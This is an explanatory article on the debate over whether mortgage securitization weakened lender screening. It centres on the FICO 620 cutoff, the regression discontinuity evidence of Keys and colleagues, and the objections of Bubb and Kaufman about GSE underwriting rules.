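# Did securitization loosen mortgage screening? The evidence from the FICO 620 cutoff onward

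## Loan sales, credit scores and what a cutoff can reveal

Securitization means pooling loans and selling claims on their payments to investors. American lenders financed 67.6 percent of their new mortgage lending this way in 2006, according to trade figures that Bubb and Kaufman cite in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*. Soon afterwards, defaults on subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) set off a financial crisis, and economists asked whether lenders had become less careful in screening borrowers because they did not expect to keep the loans for long.

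The best-known evidence comes from loans made around a credit score of 620. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) reported that certain loans to borrowers just above that score defaulted more often than loans to borrowers just below it, and attributed this to the greater ease of selling loans above the cutoff. Other economists, including Bubb and Kaufman, replied that lenders had instructions to check applicants below 620 more closely, regardless of who ended up owning the loan. Resolving the dispute requires understanding how mortgages are sold and when a cutoff is evidence of cause.

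### From the applicant to the investor

Suppose a family applies for a $200,000 mortgage. The lender that approves the application and makes the loan is the originator. If the originator keeps the loan on its books as a portfolio loan, it collects the interest and carries the risk. If the family stops paying and the house sells for $150,000 in foreclosure, the originator loses $50,000 before legal costs.

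Ashcraft and Schuermann (2008), in *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*, describe what happens when the originator sells the loan instead. An arranger, in some cases an investment bank, buys it along with many others. In their example, the arranger pays $102 million for loans with a principal of $100 million because it expects years of interest. At that rate, the premium on the family's loan is $4,000. The arranger then sells the pool to a trust, a legal shell that protects investors if the originator or the arranger goes bankrupt. The trust issues securities paid from the monthly mortgage payments, and an asset manager buys some of them for, say, a pension fund. A separate company, the servicer, collects the payments and handles any foreclosure.

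If the family defaults now, the investors in the trust lose the $50,000. The originator keeps its premium and fees and owes nothing, provided it told the truth about the loan.

An example with invented figures shows how selling loans might weaken screening, the effort a lender spends to find out whether an applicant is sound. Suppose an extra check on each applicant costs the originator $300 and lowers the default rate by one percentage point. If each default costs $50,000, the check saves $500 per loan, so it is worthwhile for an originator that keeps every loan. An originator that expects to sell half its loans saves only $250 per loan on average, less than the check costs. The check stops being worthwhile once the chance of sale exceeds 40 percent. The chance of a sale matters more than the sale itself because the originator decides how carefully to screen before it knows whether it will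 sell the loan.

Economists call this moral hazard: taking less care because someone else bears the cost of failure. The calculation assumes that buyers pay the same price whether or not the originator made the check. Buyers had reason to prevent originators from skipping checks. They made originators vouch for the loans and buy back those that broke the warranty or defaulted soon after the sale. They also audited originators, sometimes left them holding a share of the loans, and counted on their concern for their reputation. An originator needs enough capital to keep a buyback promise, as Ashcraft and Schuermann point out, and many subprime originators failed in 2007. Both sides of the dispute treat how much screening survived under these arrangements as an empirical question.

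### What a lender can pass on

Moral hazard depends on information that the buyer cannot see. Keys and colleagues explain it by distinguishing hard information from soft. Hard information is whatever a lender can record and hand over: the size of the loan, the value of the house, the credit score. American mortgage lenders usually use the FICO score, which the Fair Isaac Corporation's software computes from a borrower's credit history. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower chance of trouble, from a missed payment to a bankruptcy, over the next two years. The score does not account for income or assets. Soft information, such as how secure the applicant's job looks, takes effort for a loan officer to learn and is hard to write into a contract. Investors buy loans based on hard information, so they pay the originator for a good score but not for checking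 the applicant's job security.

The amount left to the lender's judgement depends on the paperwork. A borrower with full documentation proves both income and assets. A borrower with limited documentation gives some information about assets but none about income, and one with no documentation gives neither. Keys and colleagues grouped the last two as low-documentation loans and reasonably expected lax screening to do the most damage there, because the files contain so little. Loans with full documentation are a useful comparison, since a fall in screening should show up less among them.

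Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), buy mortgages and guarantee the securities they issue, so they, rather than the investors, bear the loss when a loan defaults. Private-label securities, issued by investment banks and others, have no government-backed guarantee. Their investors relied instead on the structure of the deal, which ranked the securities so that some absorbed losses before others. In 2001, private-label issuers issued about $240 billion of mortgage securities, against $1,088 billion from the agencies (the GSEs and the government body Ginnie Mae). By 2006, private-label issuance had overtaken agency issuance, at $1,033 billion against $905 billion, according to Ashcraft and Schuermann.

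Loan size also determines who can buy a mortgage. The GSEs may not buy mortgages above a limit set by Congress, which was $417,000 at the time of the crisis. Mortgages below the limit are called conforming loans, and those above it are called jumbo loans. An originator had to keep a jumbo loan or sell it to a private-label buyer, but could in principle sell a conforming loan to either a GSE or a private-label buyer, even if the borrower was subprime.

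### Why sold loans and boom years make poor evidence

Comparing loans that originators sold with loans they kept does not show whether securitization loosened screening, because the two groups differ for other reasons. If an originator checks every applicant with the same care but sells the loans it privately doubts, the sold loans will default more often even though screening did not change. This is adverse selection, in which a seller who knows more than the buyer sells the worse items and keeps the better ones. Buyers can cause the opposite error by taking only the safest-looking loans. The sold loans may then perform well even if the prospect of selling made the originator careless.

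Comparing sold and kept loans would be unreliable even if a lottery decided which ones were sold. An originator that expects to sell most of its loans may screen all of them less carefully, including the few it ends up keeping. Sold and kept loans would then default at the same rate, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that selling had no effect.

It is hard to isolate the effect of securitization by comparing years. The ratio of subprime securities issued to subprime loans made rose from 46 percent in 2001 to 75 percent in 2006, and subprime delinquencies rose by half between 2005 and 2007. These increases suggest a link, but much else changed in those years. Keys and colleagues mention the rise in house prices and the changing role of the GSEs, either of which could have drawn riskier borrowers into the market. When prices later fell, borrowers in difficulty could no longer sell their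 houses for enough to repay their loans, so the same quality of screening would have led to more defaults. The longer record also fits poorly with a simple link between securitization and defaults. Bubb and Kaufman note that the securitization rate for all mortgages was already 65.3 percent in 1993, barely below its 2006 level, and no comparable wave of defaults followed.

### A scholarship, an exam and a line

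A better test needs borrowers who are alike in everything except how easily a lender could sell their loans, and a fixed cutoff can supply them. Regression discontinuity compares cases just above and just below a cutoff to estimate the effect of what changes there. Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced the method in 1960 to study how merit awards affected students' later careers, as Lee and Lemieux (2010) recount in *Regression Discontinuity Designs in Economics*.

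If a scholarship goes to everyone who scores at least 50 on an exam, comparing all the winners with all the losers would mistake differences in ability for effects of the money. But students who scored 49 and 50 are nearly alike, separated by about one question, so comparing them better isolates the scholarship's effect. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, define a regression discontinuity design by a score, a cutoff, and a rule that assigns the treatment, here the scholarship, to everyone at or above the cutoff.

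Say that 30 percent of students right at the line would go on to graduate school without the scholarship, that the share rises by one point with each mark, and that the scholarship adds eight points. Then 29 percent of the students on 49 go on, and 38 percent of those on 50. The raw gap is nine points, but one of them is simply what a mark is worth. The following equation separates the two:

Y = a + bT + f(score) + T g(score) + error

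Y is the outcome, here the share going to graduate school. T is 1 for students at or above the cutoff and 0 for those below. The score is measured from the cutoff, so 50 marks becomes 0. The term a is the level the outcome approaches as scores rise to the cutoff from below (30 percent), and f traces how the outcome changes with the score. T g(score) lets that curve take a different shape above the cutoff, and the error accounts for chance variation. Both f and g equal zero at the cutoff, so b is the whole difference between the two sides there, which is eight points in the example.

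Keys and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to mortgages, with 620 as the cutoff. The coefficient b is the jump at 620 in Y, which is either the number of loans at each score or the default rate. A borrower at 621 should be a very slightly better risk than one at 619. If loans at 621 default more often than loans at 619, something other than the borrowers' credit histories must have changed between the two scores.

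The value of b depends partly on the curves, f, that the researcher chooses. Few cases fall close to the cutoff, so the estimate must also use scores further away, and a badly chosen f can make a smooth trend look like a jump. FICO scores are also whole numbers, so there are none between 619 and 620. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that the standard methods may need changing when many cases share each value of the score.

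### When a jump means what it seems to mean

Comparing people just above and just below a cutoff is valid only if they cannot precisely control which side they land on, though they may have some influence over their scores. Lee and Lemieux illustrate this with an exam in which half of the questions are trivial and the pass mark is 50 percent. Able students who know that passing earns a scholarship check their answers and make sure they pass, while weaker students who have not heard of it make careless mistakes. Everyone who narrowly fails then belongs to the second group, so the comparison is invalid. If the questions are hard enough that checking cannot guarantee a pass, luck decides who lands just above or just below the line, and the comparison is valid.

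One standard check is to count cases on each side of the cutoff, because a pile-up just past it suggests that people have sorted themselves. The number of mortgages jumps at 620, but lenders' decisions could produce that jump without any sorting by borrowers. Keys and colleagues therefore looked at credit scores in the whole American population in 2004 and found no jump at 620. They add that a borrower typically needs three to six months to raise a score.

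In the scholarship example, the share of people treated goes from zero to 100 percent at the cutoff. The share of mortgages sold changes less sharply at 620, since originators sell some loans below that score and keep some above it. Researchers call this a fuzzy design, and it requires two further conditions.

The first stage shows that the supposed cause changes at the cutoff, so the chance of selling a loan must be higher at 620 than at 619. The exclusion restriction requires that nothing else affecting defaults changes there. When both hold, dividing the jump in the default rate by the jump in the chance of sale gives the size of the effect. Suppose the chance of sale rises from 60 to 80 percent at the cutoff and the default rate rises from 5 to 6 percent. Dividing one point by twenty shows that each ten-point rise in the chance of sale adds half a point to the default rate. If the chance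 of sale is 60 percent on both sides, the effect can't be calculated, and a jump in defaults must have some other source.

The exclusion restriction would fail if a school placed everyone who reached 50 marks in an honors class as well as paying them the scholarship. The jump in later success would be real, but nobody could tell how much of it the money had caused. The same problem arises with mortgages if a lender examines applications below 620 more closely for reasons unrelated to selling the loans. Bubb and Kaufman stress that having similar borrowers on both sides of 620 does not rule this out, because the lender's conduct changes at the cutoff.

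They raise another problem that would remain even if both conditions held. Buyers who prefer loans above 620 make more credit available there, and some of it goes to applicants whom lenders would otherwise have rejected. Defaults could therefore rise at the cutoff even if every originator screened as carefully as before. So a jump in defaults, even one caused by loan sales, would not by itself establish moral hazard. Because the jump would be measured among borrowers near 620, it would also provide little evidence about those at 750.

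Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, attribute much of the method's credibility to an assignment rule that exists beforehand and that anyone can verify. A scholarship committee, for example, publishes its pass mark and what students receive for reaching it. Lenders and loan buyers plainly used 620 as a cutoff, but economists disagreed about whether it governed loan purchases or the screening of applicants.

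## How 620 became a dividing line in mortgage lending, 1995 to 2008

Lenders had scored applicants for credit cards and car loans for decades before scoring spread to mortgages. Until the mid-1990s, mortgage underwriting, the work of assessing and deciding on applications, depended mostly on one person's judgment of the file. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages* (Avery, Bostic and colleagues, 1996) noted that underwriters disagreed about which facts signalled risk, that lenders could not be sure their staff applied one standard, and that the work was slow and costly. In 1995 Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae each wrote to the thousands of lenders that sold them loans, strongly encouraging them to use credit scores, and these letters established 620 as an important cutoff.

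### Two letters in 1995

Freddie Mac was the first to write to lenders, in a letter dated July 11, 1995, from Michael Stamper, its executive vice president for risk management. The letter, which Bubb and Kaufman quote at length, set three levels of review based on the borrower's FICO score. For a score above 660, the lender only had to do a "basic" review, confirming that the borrower was willing to repay. For a score between 620 and 660, it had to do a "comprehensive" review covering every aspect of the borrower's credit history. Below 620, it had to be "cautious" and examine the history in particular detail. Unless there were extenuating circumstances, it had to treat a score that low as a strong sign that the applicant was not willing enough to repay.

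Stamper thought that lenders were becoming less careful. In an interview the following month in American Banker's *Agencies*, he said that loans were growing relative to house values, that borrowers owed more relative to their incomes, and that more of them had poor credit histories. A wave of refinancing had ended, leaving too many lenders competing for too few loans. He worried that they were now looking for ways to qualify people they would not have considered a year and a half earlier. Freddie Mac also decided to review more of the risky loans itself, using scores to find them. Originators selling low-scoring loans could therefore expect more scrutiny from the buyer as well as more work of their own.

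Fannie Mae followed on October 24 with a letter from Robert Engelstad, a senior vice president. Its research showed that borrowers with scores of 620 or less were a very small percentage of the total but accounted for about half of the eventual defaults. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reported that loans below 620 typically made up about 1 percent of a portfolio. The two figures probably describe different sets of loans. If they described the same set, low-scoring borrowers would have defaulted at about 99 times the rate of the others.

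The chance of default falls gradually as the score rises, so even a very large difference between the groups above and below 620 does not mean that risk changes abruptly there. The GSEs needed a cutoff and chose a round number. Fannie Mae would have found much the same concentration of defaults below 615 or 625.

Bubb and Kaufman cite research by Martha Poon, who found that after Freddie Mac adopted its thresholds, Fannie Mae began to receive loans that Freddie Mac had already rejected. Fannie Mae swiftly copied the thresholds to stop this adverse selection. In its letter, it warned lenders that the loans they sold to it should be no riskier than those they sold to Freddie Mac. To give them time to adapt, Fannie Mae promised not to make them buy back old loans that fell short of the new standard, and for a transitional period it would not rely on scores alone when it reviewed its purchases.

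### A warning that lenders read as a minimum

Neither company refused loans below 620. Fannie Mae stated in its 1997 guidance that it set no minimum score. It called the risk below 620 "very high" but let the underwriter approve the loan if compensating factors, such as a large down payment, outweighed the score. Above 660 the lender had only to verify that the credit history was complete. Lenders had agreed by contract to follow such instructions, and one that ignored them risked a lawsuit and the loss of its largest customers.

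Many lenders nonetheless treated 620 as a minimum. The Los Angeles Times article *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier* describes a 1997 memorandum in which David Andrukonis, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, told lenders that 620 was not a "line of acceptability". They had been declining to proceed with loans meant for sale to the GSEs when the applicant scored below that number. An applicant at 610 might be weak but acceptable, and one at 630 might be a bad risk. Someone refinancing with a score of 585 could qualify with equity of, for example, 30 percent of the home's value.

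The misreading matters for the later dispute because a lender that wrongly believed the GSEs would refuse a loan at 619 expected to keep that loan if it made it. The lender therefore had the same reason to be careful as if the GSEs really would refuse the loan. In some offices, an instruction about checking loans could thus have the same effect as a rule about buying them. The whole market cannot have made this mistake for long. *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (Bubb and Kaufman 2011) reports that the GSEs owned 56 percent of the conforming loans made in 2003–2007 to borrowers scoring 600 to 619, measured six months after the loans were made. However, that figure leaves out the applicants whom lenders turned away.

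The GSEs' guidelines on loan eligibility do not support the claim by Keys and colleagues that the GSEs set a minimum score of 620. Freddie Mac placed scores below 620 in a category for cautious review, and Fannie Mae expressly denied having a minimum. Avery and colleagues, whom Keys and colleagues cite for the claim, use 620 only as an example of a cutoff that a lender might choose, and add that some customers below it will still get credit. Bubb and Kaufman have the better evidence on the wording of the GSEs' rules before 2008.

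### From a score to "approve" or "refer"

Underwriting software made the 620 cutoff part of everyday lending. Freddie Mac introduced Loan Prospector in 1995, and Fannie Mae had a similar program, Desktop Underwriter. Most originators came to use one or the other. A lender enters application details such as the credit score, the loan size relative to the house's value, and the borrower's debts relative to income. The program estimates the risk of default from all of these together, and at this stage one point of credit score makes almost no difference.

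The program then applies a second layer of rules, which Bubb and Kaufman call "overwrites". These can change the result for certain categories of borrowers, including those with scores below 620. Finally, the program returns a message, which is never "reject". Desktop Underwriter returns "approve" or "refer", and Loan Prospector returns "accept" or "caution".

Suppose two couples with the same income and debts apply for the same loan on identical houses, and one scores 620 and the other 619. Their estimated risks are practically equal, but the overwrite applies only to the second couple, who are more likely to get a "refer". If the first couple get an "approve", the lender usually makes the loan on that basis. If the second couple get a "refer", the lender may underwrite the loan manually, much as it would have done before the software existed. It asks about irregular sources of income, checks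 their cash reserves, and asks them to explain any recent missed payments or loss of income. A loan officer may also interview them in person before someone weighs all the information and decides.

If the lender approves the second couple's loan, either the GSEs or private-label securitizers can still buy it. Securitizers commonly bought loans that the software had first referred. Referral was ordinary in such automated systems. Avery and colleagues report that one large mortgage insurer approved about 30 percent of applications automatically and sent the rest to its underwriters.

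The message could therefore change how carefully a lender checked an applicant without changing the lender's chance of selling the loan. A lender that planned to sell all its loans, and would otherwise have skipped an interview to save money, was more likely to get a prompt to investigate an applicant who scored 619 than one who scored 620.

How strictly the software applied this cutoff in every year is less certain. Bubb and Kaufman base their claim that the cutoffs were in the code on a conversation with Freddie Mac executives in October 2009. In 2000, Fannie Mae changed Desktop Underwriter to calculate its own rating from the borrower's credit report, although lenders still had to supply a FICO score. The evidence for an abrupt change at exactly 620 in the boom years is therefore stronger for Loan Prospector. Freddie Mac could also change Loan Prospector's decisions centrally. In July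 2006, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Housing Goals Prompt Freddie Underwriting Changes* (2006), it was adjusting the program to approve thousands of borderline borrowers, partly to meet its affordable housing goals.

### The same software for other buyers' loans

These programs spread well beyond the loans that lenders sold to the GSEs, so the line in the software may also be relevant to the subprime loans that private-label securitizers bought. When Freddie Mac created Loan Prospector, it worked with the rating agency Standard & Poor's to validate the program for loans that Freddie Mac could not buy. By the time Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, discussed the wider use of scoring in American Banker's interview *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, the company had developed scoring models with Standard & Poor's for jumbo and subprime loans.

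Private-label securitizers often required originators to use Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software; Bubb and Kaufman give Washington Mutual in 2006 as an example. IndyMac, which made subprime and jumbo loans, used the software on loans it sold to private-label securitizers. Lenders also used it on applications for portfolio loans. A borrower with a score of 619 could therefore get a "refer" on a loan that neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac would own.

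This evidence establishes that the practice existed but does not show how common it was. Some large lenders had their own programs, such as Countrywide's CLUES and GMAC-RFC's Assetwise. Many of these rival programs also used FICO scores, but they may not have treated 619 and 620 differently. Keys and colleagues concentrate on low-documentation subprime loans, and Bubb and Kaufman do not report what share of those loans passed through software with a break at 620.

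### Signs that buyers used 620

Keys and colleagues collected evidence that the line also mattered to the people who bought and rated loans. The rating agencies Fitch and Standard & Poor's used 620 in estimating the default probabilities of subprime loans when they rated the securities backed by them. These estimates could affect what an originator earned. When an agency expects more defaults from a pool, it wants more of the pool in the lower-ranked securities, so the arranger can sell less of it at the best price and has less to pay for the loans. If a rating model raised the expected default rate sharply below 620, a loan at 619 would be worth less to a private-label buyer than one at 620, even if the borrowers were almost identical. The loan at 619 might still sell, but at a lower price.

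Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason surveyed the market for high-risk mortgages in 1999 and found that 620 was a rule of thumb for subprime loans. Keys and colleagues later examined the origination matrices of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders and found that nearly all used 620 as a threshold. These matrices are tables, like Countrywide's rate sheet, in which a loan officer looks up the terms available for a given credit score, loan size relative to house value, and level of documentation.

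A lender could have based a threshold in its matrix on what private-label buyers paid or on the GSEs' instructions for checking applicants, and the threshold alone does not show which. The same uncertainty applies to a rule that Keys and colleagues found on the website of Advantage Mortgage, a subprime lender whose loans were securitized. The rule required a second review of every loan with a score below 620, however strong the collateral or the borrower's ability to pay. Keys and colleagues cite this as evidence that lenders took more care where loans were harder to sell. But Freddie Mac had also been asking for a second review since 1995, and a lender following that instruction would have written the same rule.

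### The minimum score of 2008

Fannie Mae had no minimum FICO score for the loans it bought until 2008, when it introduced one with exceptions for certain manually underwritten loans. Bubb and Kaufman do not give the initial minimum. The minimum was later 620, until Fannie Mae removed it in 2025.

In 2005 the second couple's lender could review their application carefully after a "refer", approve the loan and sell it to Fannie Mae. Under a minimum score of 620, Fannie Mae would not buy the loan even after the same review, unless an exception applied. Private-label buyers offered little alternative, because their issuance of mortgage securities fell from $707 billion in 2007 to $58 billion in 2008.

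Loan records from before and after 2008 should be read separately. Bubb and Kaufman find that the jump in the number of loans at 620 was only about 6 percent for loans made in 1997–2000, grew throughout the boom, and was largest in 2009–2010. Fannie Mae had no minimum score during the growth up to 2007. Later, some lenders may have made fewer loans below 620 because they could not sell them, so part of the largest jumps may come from eligibility rather than closer checking. More recent descriptions can hide this change. *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data*, published by FICO, which sells the score, refers to 620 as the cutoff that the GSEs have "historically" used for approving loans, but before 2008 they bought large numbers of loans below it.

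The dispute over securitization mainly concerns loans made from 2001 to 2006. In 2004, a lender might have checked an applicant with a score of 619 more closely because its software returned a "refer", because a private-label buyer would pay less for the loan, or because its own manual required a second review for reasons no one had recorded. All three could apply to the same application. The documents show that the GSEs wanted closer checking below 620 and that rating agencies treated loans below 620 as riskier, but not which of these changed lenders' conduct. That leaves open whether 620 in those years was a rule for buying loans, a rule for checking applicants, or both.

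## The finding that loans just above 620 defaulted more, 2008 to 2010

Keys and colleagues argued that private-label investors had adopted the GSEs' wariness of scores below 620, which made loans just above the line easier to sell. Their main result was that low-documentation subprime loans just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 percent more often than those just below. About 5 percent of such loans defaulted within two years, so the gap is about five to ten extra defaults per thousand loans.

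The estimate of how much more loans just above 620 defaulted changed little between drafts. In April 2008 Keys and colleagues put it at 20 percent, while an abstract by Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) for a finance conference in Dalian gives a range of 10 to 22 percent. The December 2008 draft, which sets out the estimates in detail, gives 10 to 25 percent, as does the version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2010.

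### The loans in the sample

The records came from LoanPerformance, a commercial database of mortgages in private-label pools. By the end of 2006 it held 16.5 million loans from more than 8,000 pools. The provider estimated that it covered over 90 percent of securitized subprime loans. It told Keys and colleagues that the rest were missing because some lenders wanted privacy, and that it had not selected loans by any feature of the loan or the borrower.

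From this database they took loans made between January 2001 and December 2006 to buy owner-occupied houses, townhouses and condominiums. They excluded federally insured loans, as well as Alt-A loans (a grade between prime and subprime), which the database covered poorly. Their yearly counts add up to about 1.08 million low-documentation loans and 1.56 million full-documentation loans. The low-documentation market grew almost tenfold, from 35,427 loans in 2001 to 344,308 in 2005. Its borrowers' average score rose from 630 to 655 over the whole period, which fits a market that expanded mostly above 620.

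The database contains only loans that lenders sold, not the loans they kept or the applications they rejected. Keys and colleagues could therefore count the sold loans at each score, but they could not use it to calculate what share of applicants got a loan or what share of the loans made at 619 or 620 were sold to investors.

### Twice as many loans above the line

For each year they counted the low-documentation loans at every score from 500 to 800, which reduced the sample to about 300 points. They then estimated the jump at 620 with the regression discontinuity equation. The curve on each side was a seventh-order polynomial, with the score again measured from the cutoff:

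f(score) = c₁ score + c₂ score² + ... + c₇ score⁷

Seven terms allow a curve to change direction up to six times, enough to follow almost any smooth pattern. But a few points near the end of such a curve can change it substantially, and the researcher measures the jump at the end. Statisticians later warned against such high-order polynomials. Keys and colleagues reported that third-order and fifth-order curves gave similar results, as did straight lines fitted to the scores nearest the cutoff. They also tried the method on artificial data. When the data had no jump, a test designed to give a false positive 5 percent of the time did so 6 percent of the time. When the data had a jump, the test found it 92 percent of the time.

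Their estimates for low-documentation loans, in the December 2008 draft, were as follows.

| Year of loan | Jump in number of loans at 620 | Average number of loans per score | Jump in default rate at 620 (percentage points) | Average default rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 37 | 117 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 2002 | 124 | 177 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| 2003 | 355 | 413 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 2004 | 737 | 831 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
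| 2005 | 1,722 | 1,148 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
| 2006 | 1,716 | 903 | 4.4 | 15.5 |

In 2005 the number of loans jumped by 1,722 at the cutoff, or 150 percent of that year's average of 1,148 loans per score. Keys and colleagues put the average jump across the six years at about 110 percent, with a range from 73 to 193 percent. The 73 percent figure, for 2001, is doubtful because their text gives a jump of 85 loans but their table gives only 37, or 31 percent of the average. Using the table's figure lowers the six-year average only slightly, to about 103 percent.

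These percentages compare the jump with the average over all scores between 500 and 800, not strictly 620 with 619. Loans are scarce at the extremes of that range. In the plotted counts for 2004, which give a more direct comparison, Keys and colleagues saw roughly twice as many loans just above 620 as just below it.

Fitting a flexible curve can produce a false jump, so they ran a permutation test, estimating the jump at every other score in turn, for about 300 estimates. If false cutoffs such as 571 or 688 had regularly produced jumps as large as the one at 620, then 620 would not be special. With the six years pooled and each year's average removed, the jump at 620 was about 780 loans. Its p-value was 0.003, meaning that a jump that large would turn up about three times in a thousand if 620 were an ordinary score. The test is good evidence that someone in the market was using 620, but it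 cannot show who or why.

### More defaults among better scores

Keys and colleagues counted a loan as in default if its payments were at least 60 days late, it was in foreclosure, or the bank had taken possession of the house. For each score they calculated the share of the money lent that was in default 10 to 15 months after the loans were made, and fitted the same kind of curves.

The default rate rose as the score passed 620 in every year, when it should have drifted down slightly. For 2005 loans the jump was 2.3 percentage points on an average default rate of 7.8 percent, and for 2006 loans it was 4.4 points on 15.5 percent, both about 29 percent of the average. The evidence is weaker for 2001, where the estimate is indistinguishable from zero, and for 2004, where it falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

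Default also jumped under other definitions. Pooling all years, Keys and colleagues found a jump of 1.9 points for loans at least 60 days late, 2.8 points for loans at least 90 days late, and 2.5 points for loans in foreclosure or repossessed. When they counted loans instead of dollars, the jump at 60 days was 2.5 points. The permutation test gave p-values between 0.004 and 0.020 for all of these jumps. A loan 90 days late is also 60 days late, so it is odd that the stricter definition has the larger jump. The difference is small enough to be noise in the fitted curves, and it suggests that no single estimate is accurate to better than about a point.

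The headline estimate of 10 to 25 percent seems to come from a separate calculation that did not use the polynomials. Keys and colleagues took only loans with scores from 615 to 624 and followed each one month by month, which gave 1.39 million monthly records. They estimated the chance that a loan was in default in a given month, controlling for the score, the interest rate, the size of the loan relative to the house, the loan's age, and the income and racial makeup of the neighborhood. Loans at 620 to 624 were more likely to be in default by 0.4 percentage points. The estimate nearly tripled, to 1.1 points, in a version that also controlled for the year of the loan and let the effects of the borrower's and loan's characteristics differ on the two sides of 620. The average default rate across all monthly records was 4.45 percent, so the increases are about 9 and 25 percent, almost exactly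 the published range.

This calculation also has the advantage of using only loans with scores near 620, so loans with scores as distant as 520 or 740 do not affect the estimate. Keys and colleagues found similar but less precise results when they narrowed the band further.

The gap between the two groups opened about four months after the loans were made and lasted for two years. Keys and colleagues noted that originators had to take back loans that defaulted in the first three months, so lenders still had reason to weed out applicants who would default at once. But a loan can hardly become 60 days late before its third or fourth month, so the timing is weak evidence about lenders' motives. Low-documentation loans that were 60 days late seldom recovered. More than 80 percent reached 90 days late within a year, and two-thirds of those 90 days late were in foreclosure a year after that.

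Borrowers can also leave a pool by paying off the loan early, usually by refinancing. If good borrowers above 620 had refinanced sooner, the remaining loans would have had a higher default rate. But early repayment rates were about the same on both sides of 620, and a model that treated repayment and default as competing risks gave similar results.

### From a gap in defaults to weaker screening

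The database does not record how carefully lenders examined applicants, so Keys and colleagues inferred weaker screening by making several assumptions and ruling out other causes.

Keys and colleagues began with everyone who might want a mortgage. Credit scores in the whole population run smoothly through 620, so there should be about as many potential borrowers at 619 as at 620, equally creditworthy and equally keen to borrow at a given price. If twice as many loans are sold at 620 as at 619, a potential borrower at 620 has twice the chance of ending up with a sold loan. They called this chance the unconditional probability of securitization and used the difference between the two sides to measure how much easier it was to sell a loan above the line.

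Suppose there are 1,000 potential borrowers at each score, and 100 of those at 619 and 200 of those at 620 end up with sold loans. The chance of ending up with a sold loan is then 10 percent at 619 and 20 percent at 620. Lenders could have made 200 loans at each score and sold half of them at 619 and all of them at 620. They could also have made 125 loans at 619 and 250 at 620 and sold 80 percent of both. In the second case, the lending rate (the share of potential borrowers who get a loan) doubles, while the securitization rate (the share of those loans that lenders sell) stays the same. A database of sold loans would show the same counts in both cases.

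A lender's stake in a loan depends on the chance of selling it, not on how many loans are sold. If that chance is 80 percent on both sides of the cutoff, the lender has the same reason to be careful at 619 as at 620. Keys and colleagues held that their argument did not require them to know how many people applied, how many were refused, or how many loans lenders kept. Lenders only had to know that a loan to a potential borrower at 620 was more likely to be securitized. Their own background figures suggest that much of the jump in sold loans came from lenders making more loans at 620. Their data provider estimated that more than 92 percent of non-agency loans were securitized from 2004 on. If lending had not changed at 620, the number of sold loans could have doubled only if lenders sold at most half of their loans at 619, far below the market average. Lenders may well have made more loans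 at 620 because they expected to sell them more easily, but the counts cannot establish this, and Bubb and Kaufman based their objection on that gap.

The argument also depends on screening being costly and on buyers paying only for hard information. Investors and rating agencies used the same variables that appear in the LoanPerformance records, so a lender that learned more about a borrower got no higher price for the loan. The lender gained from knowing more only if it might still bear the loss.

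If borrowers and loan terms are alike on both sides of the cutoff, and buyers see the same facts about them, any gap in defaults has to come from something the records omit. Keys and colleagues argued that this was soft information, which lenders collected at 619 and neglected at 620. In a 2009 summary for a Harvard Law School forum, they wrote that the extra defaults "must be due to a reduction in screening by lenders". That conclusion follows only if they ruled out every other explanation, which they spent most of the paper trying to do.

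### Ruling out other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that lenders offered different loans on the two sides of 620. Larger loans or higher interest rates above the line would cause more defaults without any change in screening. Pooling all years, Keys and colleagues found no unusual jump at 620 in interest rates, loan size relative to house value, debt relative to income, or penalties for early repayment. In 2005 the average interest rate was 8.2 percent, and the difference at the line was less than a tenth of a percentage point. Household income, house prices and the share of Black residents in borrowers' zip codes did not jump at 620 either, but zip code averages would hide many differences between individuals.

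The yearly estimates are a little less smooth than the pooled ones. In 2003 the average loan-to-value ratio was 2.4 points higher just above 620, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, and the jump in defaults was the largest relative to the average. Borrowers who put less money down default more often, so smaller down payments may explain part of the 2003 result. In 2006 the ratio was about a point lower above the line and interest rates were 0.2 points lower, yet defaults still jumped by 4.4 points. The gap also remains in the month-by-month calculation, which adjusts for loan-to-value ratios and interest rates.

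Lenders might also have knowingly taken on riskier borrowers above 620 because easier sales made their loans cheaper to fund. Keys and colleagues replied that in a competitive market these borrowers would have paid more, so interest rates above 620 would have been more spread out. In 2004 the distributions of rates for scores of 615 to 619 and 620 to 624 were almost identical. This is a fair answer for risks that lenders noticed and priced, but risks they noticed and did not price would not show up in interest rates.

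Adverse selection could also explain the gap, if lenders held back their better loans more often above 620 than below it. Keys and colleagues thought lenders would do this more often below 620, where loans were harder to sell, which would narrow the gap. They also looked at independent mortgage companies, which had no such choice. These companies had no deposits and little capital, paid for their loans with short-term credit, and did not keep a portfolio. Their loans just above 620 were still about 15 percent more likely to default after a year than those just below. A second set of records, from ten large servicers that handled over 60 percent of the subprime market, included loans that lenders had kept. Around 620, sold and kept loans performed alike.

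The result for independent lenders is strong evidence against selective selling, since a lender that sells every loan cannot hold back its best ones. It also narrows the ways the 620 cutoff could have affected these lenders' incentives. At 619, an independent lender feared that a loan would sit unsold on its credit line, or sell late or at a discount. The paper assumes that loans just below 620 were harder to sell, but does not measure the difference.

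Investors could in principle have picked out better loans below 620. Keys and colleagues considered this unlikely, because investors saw only the variables in the database, which changed smoothly across the cutoff, and bought pools of loans from the whole range of scores.

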